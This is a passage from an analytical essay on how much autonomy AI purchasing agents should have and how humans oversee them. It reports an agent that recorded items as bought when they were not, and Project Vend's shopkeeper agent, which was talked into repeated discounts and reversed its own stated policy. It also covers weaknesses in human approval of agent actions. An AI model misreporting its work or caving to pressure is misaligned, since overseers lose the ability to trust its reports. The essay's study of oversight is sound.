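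In a batch review, a person looks at a day's or a week's orders together, which makes patterns visible. Each of the forty overpriced orders in Darapaneni and colleagues' example looked ordinary, but anyone reading a list of them would have noticed the same vendor forty times. Even a random sample would probably have been enough. As an illustration, if 40 orders in 400 are bad and a reviewer checks 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one bad order is about 88%. If only one order in 400 is bad, the chance of finding it is 5%. Sampling is therefore good at catching repeated errors but likely to miss a single expensive mistake like the pump maker's.

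People monitoring an agent also need a way to intervene. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework (2025) proposes escalating responses instead of a single off switch. For a purchasing agent, these might begin with slowing its orders, then blocking one supplier, and finally removing the agent's power to order anything. The controls have to run outside the agent so that a faulty agent cannot ignore them. They stop only future orders, so a company that wants to cancel a confirmed order still has to ask the supplier.

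### When silence means yes

Some companies may want a compromise in which the agent announces an order, waits for a set time and places it unless somebody objects. US merger law uses a similar arrangement, in which companies planning a large merger notify the government and may usually complete the deal after 30 days if the authorities have not acted.

For a purchasing agent, the important choice is what happens when nobody answers. If silence means no, the company loses something whenever the order was right. If silence means yes, it loses something whenever the order was wrong. Write p for the chance that the order is wrong, L for the loss if a wrong order goes out, and G for the cost of failing to place a good one. As long as silence is no clue to whether the order is right, it should mean no when

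p × L > (1 − p) × G

We assumed earlier that the pump maker's $72,000 order in a disruption had a 10% chance of error and an average loss of $21,600. The left side is then $2,160, and silence should mean no only if missing a good order costs less than $2,400. At an error rate of 2%, that threshold falls to about $440 (all figures are illustrative). A stopped production line could easily cost more than either amount, so the case for letting the agent act is stronger than many supporters of approval would expect. It is weaker if the order can wait until morning at no cost, because G is then close to zero.

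The waiting period protects the company only if somebody is there to object. A two-hour period starting at two in the morning would have given the pump maker almost no protection. If the period runs only while a named buyer is on duty, the buyer has time to phone the main supplier, but the order may go out six or seven hours later. A company could also require the buyer to acknowledge the notice before the period starts, so that the order goes out only if the buyer has acknowledged the notice and then not objected.

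### Autonomy that follows the agent's record

A new employee usually gets a small signing limit that rises with experience, and a company can treat an agent the same way. The agent might begin by drafting orders, then place small ones alone, then larger ones, and return to an earlier stage after a serious error. This approach, often called graduated autonomy, lets the company rely on evidence about a particular agent instead of a general argument about trust. IMDA recommends rolling agents out gradually and continuing to monitor them.

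The evidence accumulates slowly. If an agent has placed n orders without an error, and the orders are independent, the company can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. It takes about 150 error-free orders to show that the rate is below 2%, and about 600 to show 0.5%. An agent that reorders stock every day can place that many in months. But if the pump maker's contingency rule comes into force twice a year (an illustrative rate), 150 error-free uses would take 75 years.

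An agent's record from ordinary weeks is a poor guide to how it will handle disruptions, which bring unfamiliar suppliers and unreliable data. Rehearsals with invented disruptions would help if they include the kinds of bad data that real ones bring. The record also becomes less informative whenever the system maker replaces the underlying model or the company connects a new data source. IMDA's revised framework recommends managing such changes formally because small ones can have disproportionate effects. A cautious company would lower the agent's limits after each important change and raise them again once the agent has performed well.

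### Measuring how autonomous an agent is

A company that approves one level of autonomy should be able to tell if the agent is exercising another. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, propose measuring this from records of the agent's tasks. They distinguish delegation, in which someone hands a task to the agent; consultation, in which the agent asks for information or approval before continuing; and collaboration, in which both work on the same task. Their score uses only delegation and consultation:

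- initiative rate = tasks the agent created for itself ÷ all tasks
- consultation rate = tasks on which the agent consulted someone ÷ all tasks
- autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

The company chooses the weights w₁ and w₂, which must add up to 1. Suppose the pump maker's agent handles 20 tasks during a delay, creates 12 of them itself and consults a buyer on four. With equal weights, its score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7.

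A sudden rise in this score would be a useful warning that the agent had stopped asking for permission. But the score counts every task equally. An agent that asks once for permission to send four emails and then spends $72,000 alone gets the same score as one that sends the emails alone and asks once about the money. The score can also rise because the agent splits one job into more pieces. A company would do better to record both the score and the value of the commitments the agent makes without consulting a person.

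Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in the beer game, a simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each order from the stage before. Language-model agents ran all four stages for ten simulated weeks. Each unit in stock cost €1 a week, and each unit owed to a customer cost €2. In each run, the researchers told the agent at one stage to act with one of five degrees of independence, from leaving every decision to the user to ignoring the user entirely, and kept the other three agents at the middle setting. They ran each combination of stage and setting twelve times, for a total of 240 runs.

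| Stage | Average cost | Estimated change in cost as the score goes from 0 to 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€196 | 0.167 |
| Distributor | €211 | −€211 | 0.028 |
| Wholesaler | €190 | +€60 | 0.573 |
| Retailer | €157 | +€68 | 0.018 |

The link between autonomy and cost was weak. More autonomy went with lower costs upstream, towards the factory, and higher costs downstream, near the customer. Only the distributor's and retailer's results were significant at the usual 0.05 level, and neither would remain so after a standard correction for testing four stages. A combined analysis of all the runs did support a trend along the chain (p = 0.015). Trumpler and colleagues suggest that upstream stages face more uncertainty because of the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow at each stage further from the customer. Agents there may gain more from planning independently.

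These results are not a sound basis for setting the pump maker's limits. The simulated user approved every request, so the runs only compare agents instructed to ask more or less often, and no human judgement ever changed an order. The scores also clustered near the top of the scale, with an average of 0.83. The agents performed poorly too. They were instructed to achieve a service level of at least 95%, but the retailer filled only 29% of demand on average. Part of that shortfall was unavoidable, since the retailer started with 16 units, customers wanted 24 in the first three weeks, and new orders took at least four weeks to arrive. The experiment gives a reason to test autonomy separately at each stage of a supply chain, but it can't show whether human approval would have lowered anyone's costs.

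### What EU law requires

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law requires an outside body to assess. It can also be high-risk because it has one of the uses the Act lists in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and personal credit, policing, migration, and courts and elections.

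Buying goods is not on the list, whether the buyer is a company or a public body. An ordinary purchasing agent like the pump maker's therefore falls outside Article 14. The article would cover some related systems, such as software that assigns deliveries to drivers according to their individual behaviour, which counts as managing workers. It would also cover an agent that acts as a safety component in running an electricity or water supply.

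Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires the ability to intervene. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The article requires approval beforehand mainly for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

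These duties do not apply yet because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A company can still choose stricter oversight than the law requires, or promise it in a contract.

### The facts that would settle the disagreement

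Few people on either side want a signature on every box of screws, and few would let an agent sign a ten-year exclusive contract alone. They part over orders in between, such as the pump maker's $72,000 purchase during a reported delay. For those orders, much depends on facts that a company could in principle find out:

- **Whether reviewers improve the orders they see.** Approval is worth its cost only if people catch more harm than they cause by blocking or changing good orders, and if they still do so after the hundredth request.
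- **What waiting costs.** This depends mainly on how long the backup supplier will hold the chips, which the company could ask in advance.
- **Whether people can still act after the order goes out.** Intervention by exception assumes that someone will notice the problem before the supplier confirms or the goods leave.
- **Whether the dangerous errors look unusual.** Alarms work well against a strange price or a strange supplier. If the costliest mistakes look like normal orders, only someone who examines each order has much chance of finding them, and perhaps not even then.
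- **Whether good performance in ordinary weeks carries over to a crisis.** If it does, a company can safely widen an agent's limits as its record grows. If it doesn't, the agent will have earned its freedom on routine orders and will use it for the first time when the data are at their worst.

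## The case for handling disruptions without a person

When a fire stops a chip factory, its customers all start looking for chips elsewhere at about the same time. A buyer who needs two signatures before switching suppliers may get them only after other companies have bought the spare stock. Some people therefore want agents to handle most disruptions without waiting for human approval, and they can now cite experiments in which agents ordered goods more cheaply than people did.

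### What speed is worth

*How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026), a World Economic Forum article, describes a loop in which a company detects a disruption, decides what to do, acts and learns from the result. Gieger and Metzger write that this loop once took days and can now take minutes. Much of the old delay comes from people carrying information between separate systems. A planner sees an alert, checks the stock in one program, asks purchasing for prices and waits for finance to reply. An agent with access to all of those systems can skip these handovers. Metzger works for SAP, which sells software for this purpose, but the mechanism is plausible.

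The value of acting sooner depends on how likely the goods are to be sold in the meantime. Suppose nobody is on duty for eight hours, and losing the backup supplier's chips would cost the pump maker $50,000 in stopped production if its main supplier really is late. If another customer has a 5% chance of buying the chips in any hour, there is about a one in three chance that they will be gone by morning. With a 10% chance that the order is wrong, waiting costs the company about $15,000 on average, while a review saves about $1,300. Even if the hourly chance is 0.5%, waiting still costs about $1,800, so the agent should buy at once (all figures are illustrative).

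The agent could instead reserve the chips overnight and leave the purchase to a person. But a supplier is least likely to agree to a reservation during a shortage, when the company most needs one.

Supporters of automation also cite the total cost of disruptions, but published estimates conflict. Gieger and Metzger give $86 billion for 2025, while Daws (2026), in *Supply chains detect fast, act slow*, gives about $184 billion. The figures probably cover different losses, and neither measures how much of the loss a faster response would have prevented.

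Gieger and Metzger warn that a badly governed system can make wrong decisions faster and on a larger scale, and that many companies using similar data could all rush to the same suppliers. They want companies to settle thresholds and escalation paths before a disruption and people to validate critical decisions, so their article supports pre-authorised action more than it supports removing people.

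### A forecast, and what staff would do instead

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) predicts that companies will resolve 60% of supply-chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031. Its announcement does not explain how the firm reached this figure. The announcement also cites a survey of 509 supply-chain leaders, but the finding it reports is about what they expected to drive performance over the next two years, not how many disruptions agents had resolved.

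The forecast also concerns the number of disruptions, not their cost. A hypothetical company might have 95 truck delays a year that cost $1,000 each and five supplier failures that cost $200,000 each. If agents resolve 60 of the truck delays, they have handled 60% of the disruptions but only about 5% of the losses. Gartner could therefore be right even if people still handle the disruptions that cause most of the losses. For now, Gartner advises companies to fully automate only low-risk decisions and to prepare for rapid human intervention when an automated decision fails.

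A better argument for automating the response to small disruptions is that reviewers have limited attention, a concern that also shaped IMDA's framework. In SupplyChainBrain's *How Supply Chains Can Responsibly Implement Agentic AI at Scale*, Arun Kumar of the technology firm Altimetrik proposes ranking uses of agentic AI by the damage a failure could do. An agent that picks slightly oversized cartons wastes some cardboard, and its team can correct it later. An agent that decides every day which loads travel in full trucks affects profits across the whole network, so the head of supply chain should oversee it directly.

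The hope is that people who no longer check cartons will find better suppliers and plan for crises. But Kumar also reports that 55% of the leaders in Gartner's survey expect agents to reduce their need for entry-level hires. A company that stops hiring junior buyers saves wages, but it doesn't automatically gain strategists, and in ten years it may have few people who learned the business by dealing with late deliveries.

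### Agents against students in the beer game

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence that agents can order well. It uses the beer game, the four-stage simulation in which Trumpler and colleagues' agents performed poorly. Each stage's only decision each week is how much to order or, for the factory, how much to produce. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to the next stage costs $1. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the goods take two more weeks to arrive. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that, but only the retailer sees what they buy.

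The delays make the game difficult. A player who is short of stock orders more, sees nothing arrive, orders again, and then receives all of it at once.

Long and colleagues put a language-model agent in each of the four roles and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played in teams under the same conditions. They cite earlier research in which students and experienced managers got similar results.

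In 20-week games, the student teams averaged $3,207 in costs. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini without extra help averaged $2,142. The best set-up averaged $652, 80% less than the students. It used a small open model, gave every stage the current customer demand, and capped each agent's budget. Long and colleagues call the model Qwen-3 4B in their text but Qwen2.5 3B in an appendix table, so it is unclear which produced the result.

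The newer models did far better than the older ones. When GPT-4o mini placed the orders, costs were more than twice as high as when the students did, and replacing it with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and companies can now use much stronger ones, so these averages probably understate how well agents can order today.

The 80% figure somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because a few disastrous games raised the students' average cost. The median cost among the 11 student teams in the comparison was $1,735, below GPT-5 mini's average. The best student team spent $696, close to the average of the best set-up. The agents' medians might also be lower than their averages, but Long and colleagues do not report them.

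Still, a company has to pay for its disasters, and the agents did well at avoiding them. Long and colleagues ran each model 30 times in a longer, 25-week game. Qwen-3 4B's worst run cost $2,847. Five of the seven student teams that played for 25 weeks spent more than that. One of the five spent $14,755, and another spent almost $80,000, which the researchers left out of the average as an anomaly.

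| Agents in the 25-week game | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget cap | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

The paper's text gives a range of 26% to 45% in the last column for the three models without a cap or training, but its table lists 52% for Llama 4 Maverick.

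### The agent bullwhip

Each model's runs differed widely even though the customers, instructions and rules were identical. GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average. A language model's output is partly random, so an agent in the same position can order 10 cases in one run and 14 in another.

Long and colleagues found that these differences grow along the supply chain, and they call this growth the agent bullwhip. They measure it by replaying the same game many times and comparing neighbouring stages:

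Ψₖ(t) = variance across runs of stage k's order in week t ÷ variance across runs of stage k − 1's order in week t

Stage k − 1 is one step closer to the customer. A ratio above 1 means the agents' inconsistency increases upstream. If the retailer's orders for week 15 have a standard deviation of two cases across the runs and the wholesaler's have a standard deviation of six, the ratio is 36 ÷ 4, or 9 (illustrative figures). The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much orders vary from week to week within one game, whereas this ratio compares the same week in different runs. Long and colleagues also use the term for inconsistency that grows over time at a single stage.

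To check that changing demand was not the cause, they ran the game with customers who bought exactly four cases every week. The orders still varied from run to run, most of all upstream and in the later weeks.

A simplified mathematical model explains why. Each stage forecasts demand by giving a weight λ to the latest order it received and the remaining weight to its previous forecast. It then tries to keep enough goods in stock and on order to cover θ weeks of forecast demand. The next stage up cannot distinguish a random error in an order from a real change in demand, so it adjusts its own forecast and stock to match. Long and colleagues prove that the variance an error causes then grows at every further stage by a factor of at least

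Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

With θ at 3 and λ at 0.1, Γ is about 1.7. If all four agents make independent random errors of the same size, the variance of the factory's orders will be more than ten times that of the retailer's. The model lets agents place negative orders, which no real buyer can do, so it is better as an explanation than as a prediction.

For the pump maker, this means an agent's good average performance is only partial evidence of what it will order on a particular night. Erratic orders can also harm the company's suppliers, who would have to plan production around them.

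### What steadied the orders

Long and colleagues tried to reduce the variation in the model's orders by asking it for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer, but the orders varied about as much as before. They conclude that the problem comes more from how the model orders than from chance. The agents overreacted to shortages and overlooked goods already on the way, and a majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that most of the answers share.

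Kumar recommends comparing the agent's decisions with those of a second model, perhaps an older version, and alerting a person when they differ. This should work better than a vote if the two models make different mistakes, but Long and colleagues did not test it.

A hard budget cap was much more effective. In the 20-week games, it cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini, 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and 3% for Qwen-3 4B. In the 25-week game, where errors had longer to build up, a cap cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%. The cap prevents panic buying. An agent that runs out of stock and tries to place an enormous order can't spend more than its remaining budget, so the next stage never has to respond to the excess.

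This is a cumulative limit, like the 30-day cap that would have stopped the forty overpriced orders in Darapaneni and colleagues' example. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is difficult to choose. In their 25-week experiment, they set it at twice total customer demand, which they knew before the game began. A company in a disruption does not know its future demand, and it may have a good reason to buy far more than usual. A cap tight enough to prevent panic buying could also block that purchase.

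Small changes to the agents' instructions also had large effects. Long and colleagues changed the goal from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of the costs of stock and unfilled orders, which cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. They describe the effect on advanced models as negligible, but the average costs in their appendix rise by 22% for GPT-5 mini and by 70% for the best-performing model. Adding a five-week history of demand and an analysis of its swings helped GPT-4o mini, but the newer models did worse with it than with the current week's demand alone. A company should therefore test changes to an agent's instructions or data as carefully as changes to the agent's spending limit.

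Further training gave the best results. The researchers had Qwen-3 4B play groups of simulated games with varying demand. After each group, they compared the costs that followed each decision with those in the other games and adjusted the model to make the cheaper decisions more likely. All four stages shared one model, so it learned from the whole chain. Its average cost fell from $1,585 to $952, and the cost of its worst run fell from $2,847 to $1,353. No order in any of the 30 test runs reached 100 cases.

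The researchers then trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's costs alone, and these models did worse than the untrained one. This is a serious obstacle outside the laboratory, because the four stages of a real supply chain usually belong to different companies, which rarely show one another their costs. The pump maker could train an agent on its own records, but that is closer to the version that failed, whereas it could set a spending cap without the other companies' cooperation.

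### Agents that run real shops

In the beer game every record is accurate and nobody haggles, but *Project Vend*, from the AI company Anthropic, involved real goods and real customers. From early 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices, reordered and answered customers' messages. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, filled the shelves and, without telling the agent, also acted as the wholesaler.

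The agent was good at finding suppliers and reordering when stock ran low, but the shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and staff talked it into one discount after another. It announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used newer models and better tools, expanded to New York and London, and largely eliminated the loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was a procedure requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but this agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots, which resembles the problem with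 majority votes.

People still corrected the agents' mistakes. Both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper no access to a payment system, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. The improved results therefore came from an agent that needed approval before it could buy anything.

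Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said in June 2026 that humans probably couldn't run the office vending machine much better than the AI does (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He also said that agents do best in simple operations, and the company's larger ventures support this.

Andon Market is a San Francisco shop run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes the local news site SFGate, reports that by September 2026 the shop's budget had shrunk from $100,000 to $60,000 and its revenue lagged far behind the cost of running the AI. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases.

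Another is a café in Stockholm, where an agent based on Google's Gemini orders the supplies. In its first weeks it bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to an Andon Labs report quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). *The barista is human* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that by May the café had made about $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, although much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs. The café was still unprofitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it logs fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in.

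These losses are weak evidence about purchasing, because perfect ordering would not save a café with so few customers. The agent's ordering mistakes are more informative. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) reports Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs' explanation that a language model can work with only a certain amount of text at once, so the agent can no longer take earlier orders into account once they drop out of that text.

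The agents in the beer game also neglected goods already on order. The pump maker's simple reorder-point program can't make this mistake because its formula always counts those goods. A company can give a language-model agent the same protection by keeping the on-order count in an ordinary database and making the agent read it before every order.

Another Andon Labs agent struggled to buy supplies for a conference held by the magazine Fortune. Staff sent it dozens of requests at once, and it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. The night before the conference it rushed to order everything, and the goods arrived barely in time, Lichtenberg reports. A disruption would put a purchasing agent under the same kind of pressure, since many deliveries can fail on the same day.

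### How much of this applies to a real disruption

The beer game tests whether an agent can choose a sensible order quantity when its records are accurate and its supplier is fixed. Agents with a spending cap now do better at this than most student teams, and there is little reason to make a person approve each routine quantity. But in the game, customer demand rises only once, from four cases to eight, and no supplier fails or sends a false record. In a disruption, a purchasing agent also has to decide whether to believe the reports it receives, which supplier to use and which terms to accept.

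The pump maker's loss came from those other decisions, so an agent that played the beer game perfectly could have placed the same order.

The experiments also provide no evidence about speed. Agents in the beer game order once a week, as the students did, and a snack shop rarely loses much by waiting until morning. The argument from speed depends instead on how quickly spare stock disappears in a shortage.

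Long and colleagues, who have the strongest results in favour of autonomous ordering, would still leave the largest disruptions to people. They expect agents to take over routine ordering so that managers have more time for strategy, supplier relationships and "navigating major disruptions".

A company that wanted to go further could test its agent by replaying its own past disruptions, including false alarms, using only the records its buyers had at the time. It would need to run each case many times, because a single good result could be luck. It could then compare the agent's average and worst purchases with what its buyers actually did.

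## Do human overrides improve automated decisions?

A buyer who changes an automated order may improve it by using information the software lacks, or may make it worse. The case for human oversight depends partly on which happens more often. Several companies have tested this by following people's changes in some cases and ignoring them in others.

### Two experiments with spare parts

A US retailer of car parts had software that flagged poor sellers for removal from its stores. Its buyers overruled the software more than half the time, and the company could not tell whether they were too proud to follow it or knew something it didn't. In an experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's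 *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*

Kesavan and Kushwaha report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* that merchants' overrides of automated decisions about car parts cut profit by 5.77%. Overrides raised profit by more than 23% for products that were new to the market and still growing, but most car parts are mature or in decline, so losses on those outweighed the gains.

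The buyers probably did better with new parts because of what suppliers told them. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. Manufacturers therefore learn which new parts are selling before independent retailers do. The software had no sales history for a new part, but a buyer could ask a contact at the manufacturer. The researchers learned in interviews that such conversations were very common.

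Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) found the opposite overall result in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. Merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the demand forecast fed into the inventory algorithm. The company used their adjusted forecasts for some products and automation alone for others. Profit was 4.92% higher with the adjustments. The trial involved 24 merchants and 17,476 products, according to the paper's *Web Appendix*.

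### Why the two results might differ

One explanation is that people acted at different points in the process. In the first trial, a buyer's veto replaced the software's decision, whereas in the second, merchants supplied information and the algorithm still did the calculation.

Other research makes this explanation plausible. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proves, in a simplified model, that people's random errors do less damage when a company asks them how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information the algorithm lacks than when it asks them for a complete forecast. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to blend their own prediction with the algorithm's, which increased their errors by 20% to 61%. When the researchers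 encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked, errors fell by 34%.

A second explanation is that the merchants in the 2025 trial knew more that the software did not. An adjustment always adds some noise, so it has to contain enough real information to make up for it. If ε is the algorithm's forecast minus actual demand, and η is the merchant's adjustment, then

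change in the variance of the error = variance of η + 2 × covariance of ε and η

The covariance is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. In the 2025 trial, the sum was 2,361 − 2 × 2,065, or about −1,768 before rounding, so the adjustments removed more error than they added. Leaving aside any constant bias, adjustments help if the algorithm is wrong, on average, by more than half the amount of the adjustment. When merchants in the trial moved a forecast by 100 units, it had on average been wrong by about 87 in the direction they corrected, well above the 50 needed for the adjustment to help.

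The merchants' knowledge was again most useful for new products. With their help, the average squared error of forecasts fell by about 60% for products in the growth stage but barely changed for established products. Knowledge of new products can't explain the whole reversal, though, because only 521 of the 17,476 products were in the growth stage, and adjustments also raised profit on established products with high margins.

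The kind of decision may matter too. The first trial concerned products that the software had identified as poor sellers, and the buyers who chose them might have been reluctant to drop them. Neither trial compared a veto with an adjustable forecast, so the cause remains uncertain. A retailer could test this by randomly assigning products to a veto, an adjustable forecast or automation alone.

The pump maker's buyer would have had a similar choice between cancelling the order for 6,000 chips, which is a veto, and correcting the false delivery record, which changes the software's input. Correcting the record has the advantage of preventing the agent from placing the same order again the next night.

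Merchants in the 2025 trial changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, including low-margin ones, but Kesavan and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the gain came from the fifth of products that earned the most gross margin. In some low-margin groups, adjustments reduced profit. The chain could apparently have kept nearly all the benefit while asking its merchants to review far fewer products.

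### Overriding prices at Zalando

Two experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando concern pricing rather than purchasing, but they cover far more products. Zalando's software sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers can override it with a deeper discount, which must be the same in every country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened when the company blocked these overrides without telling the managers.

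The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 32,000 products. To limit the commercial risk, the researchers included only the half of overrides with the worst predicted profit margins. The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products, and the company blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted margin.

| Effect of blocking overrides | Revenue | Profit |
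|---|---|---|
| First experiment: overrides predicted to be poor | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all products, with or without an override | −4% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: products with an approved override | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Of these, the half with better predictions | −51% | −32% |
| Of these, the half with worse predictions | −21% | +11% (not significant) |

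Half of the products in that experiment would have made a loss with the overrides in place, so the 237% increase started from a small total and is less dramatic than it looks. The more useful finding is that Zalando could predict which overrides would help. It could therefore block only the managers' least promising changes and allow the rest.

A purchasing department could build a similar filter, but would need to use it carefully during a disruption. Zalando's prediction relies on the same kind of forecast that the manager is trying to correct. If a buyer stops an order because of a phone call that isn't recorded in any database, the filter might score that override as a mistake.

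Two weeks is also a short time to judge discounts, since managers sometimes use them to clear stock that would otherwise go unsold. A company can change a bad price the following week but may not be able to get out of a bad order with a supplier.

### Why store managers change orders

*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar and colleagues, 2010) provides evidence closer to purchasing. It studied 19,417 item-store combinations at a supermarket chain whose software recommended orders to store managers. Managers regularly moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones. They seem to have had good reasons, because the software ignored the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales that fuller shelves could bring.

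The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes. It spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with similar amounts of stock. In this case, the managers contributed most by showing what the software had left out. Once the company has added the missing factor, managers have less reason to correct every order.

*The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, Xu's field experiment on automatic ordering, is less favourable to human overrides. Store managers delayed orders when the system recommended them, rushed to order when it didn't, and inflated the recommended quantities. They departed from the system most when it was most accurate, and were more likely to follow it when demand was hard to forecast and their judgement could have added the most. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so we can't tell how much this cost the company.

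Another study of a car-parts retailer found a weak tendency in the other direction, with managers slightly more likely to override the software for new parts and parts with volatile demand. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole report that managers overrode 48% of stocking recommendations in one product category. The researchers judged that 38% of all decisions were needless overrides and that managers should probably have overridden another 10% but didn't. The remaining overrides, roughly 10% of decisions, were useful. The managers therefore caught about half the recommendations that needed changing and made nearly four needless changes for every useful one.

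Some of those changes reflected pressure from other people. When managers overrode the software, they reduced the stock 7% of the time for company-owned stores and 37% of the time for independent stores, whose owners wanted to conserve cash. Their decisions for the independent stores were also worse. Buyers who depend on a friendly relationship with a supplier may face similar pressure.

People also adjust forecasts for factors the software has already included. Kühne Logistics University's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* describes an analysis of 30 million forecasts for a European grocery retailer. Planners adjusted about 5% of them, often to allow for weather or discounts that the system had already included, and only half of the adjustments improved the result. One remedy is to show people which factors the software already includes. Walton College's *using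 automation as a tool in forecasting* describes another, which is to let people flag a special event and have the algorithm estimate its size.

### Approving what should be refused

The people in these studies made too many changes, but a reviewer at an approval gate may accept nearly everything. Automation bias can cause this by leading people to act on a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. The second error is the greater danger when a company relies on intervention by exception.

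Human review gets worse as requests accumulate and reviewers tire. Habit can have the same effect on a reviewer who isn't tired, because after 200 good orders they have learned that "yes" is almost always right. The best recent evidence comes from people supervising software agents, mostly outside purchasing.

Anthropic, which had warned NIST about this problem, has since reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, its programming agent. That figure alone proves little, since most requests are probably harmless. But the company also had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

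An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was about to make that check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. The decline over a session may not be entirely due to fatigue. Anthropic does not say in the announcement whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session, and the testers who reached their fiftieth request may have been the ones who clicked quickly.

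People can be more critical when they have something substantial to review. Anthropic reports that the same product's users reject 39% of the plans it presents. Many of those rejections may be matters of taste, but they somewhat support the idea that a buyer's time is better spent reviewing a contingency rule or a whole day's orders than reviewing each order separately.

The information reviewers see also affects their decisions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge an agent's requests, some of them about procurement. Half of the requests broke the user's original instructions. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the next step approved 55% of these improper requests. Those who also saw the instructions and the agent's earlier steps, arranged to show their combined effect, approved 24%. A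 third group saw the same information in chronological order and approved 32.5%, which suggests that most of the improvement came from having more information. The difference between 24% and 32.5% could be due to chance.

With the fuller display, however, reviewers took about twice as long and refused 14% of good requests instead of 8%. If these rates carried over to a company where only 2% of requests are bad, then out of every 1,000 requests, the fuller display would stop about six more bad ones and block about 57 more good ones. Real reviewers would probably refuse fewer good requests if bad ones were that rare, but they might also catch fewer bad ones.

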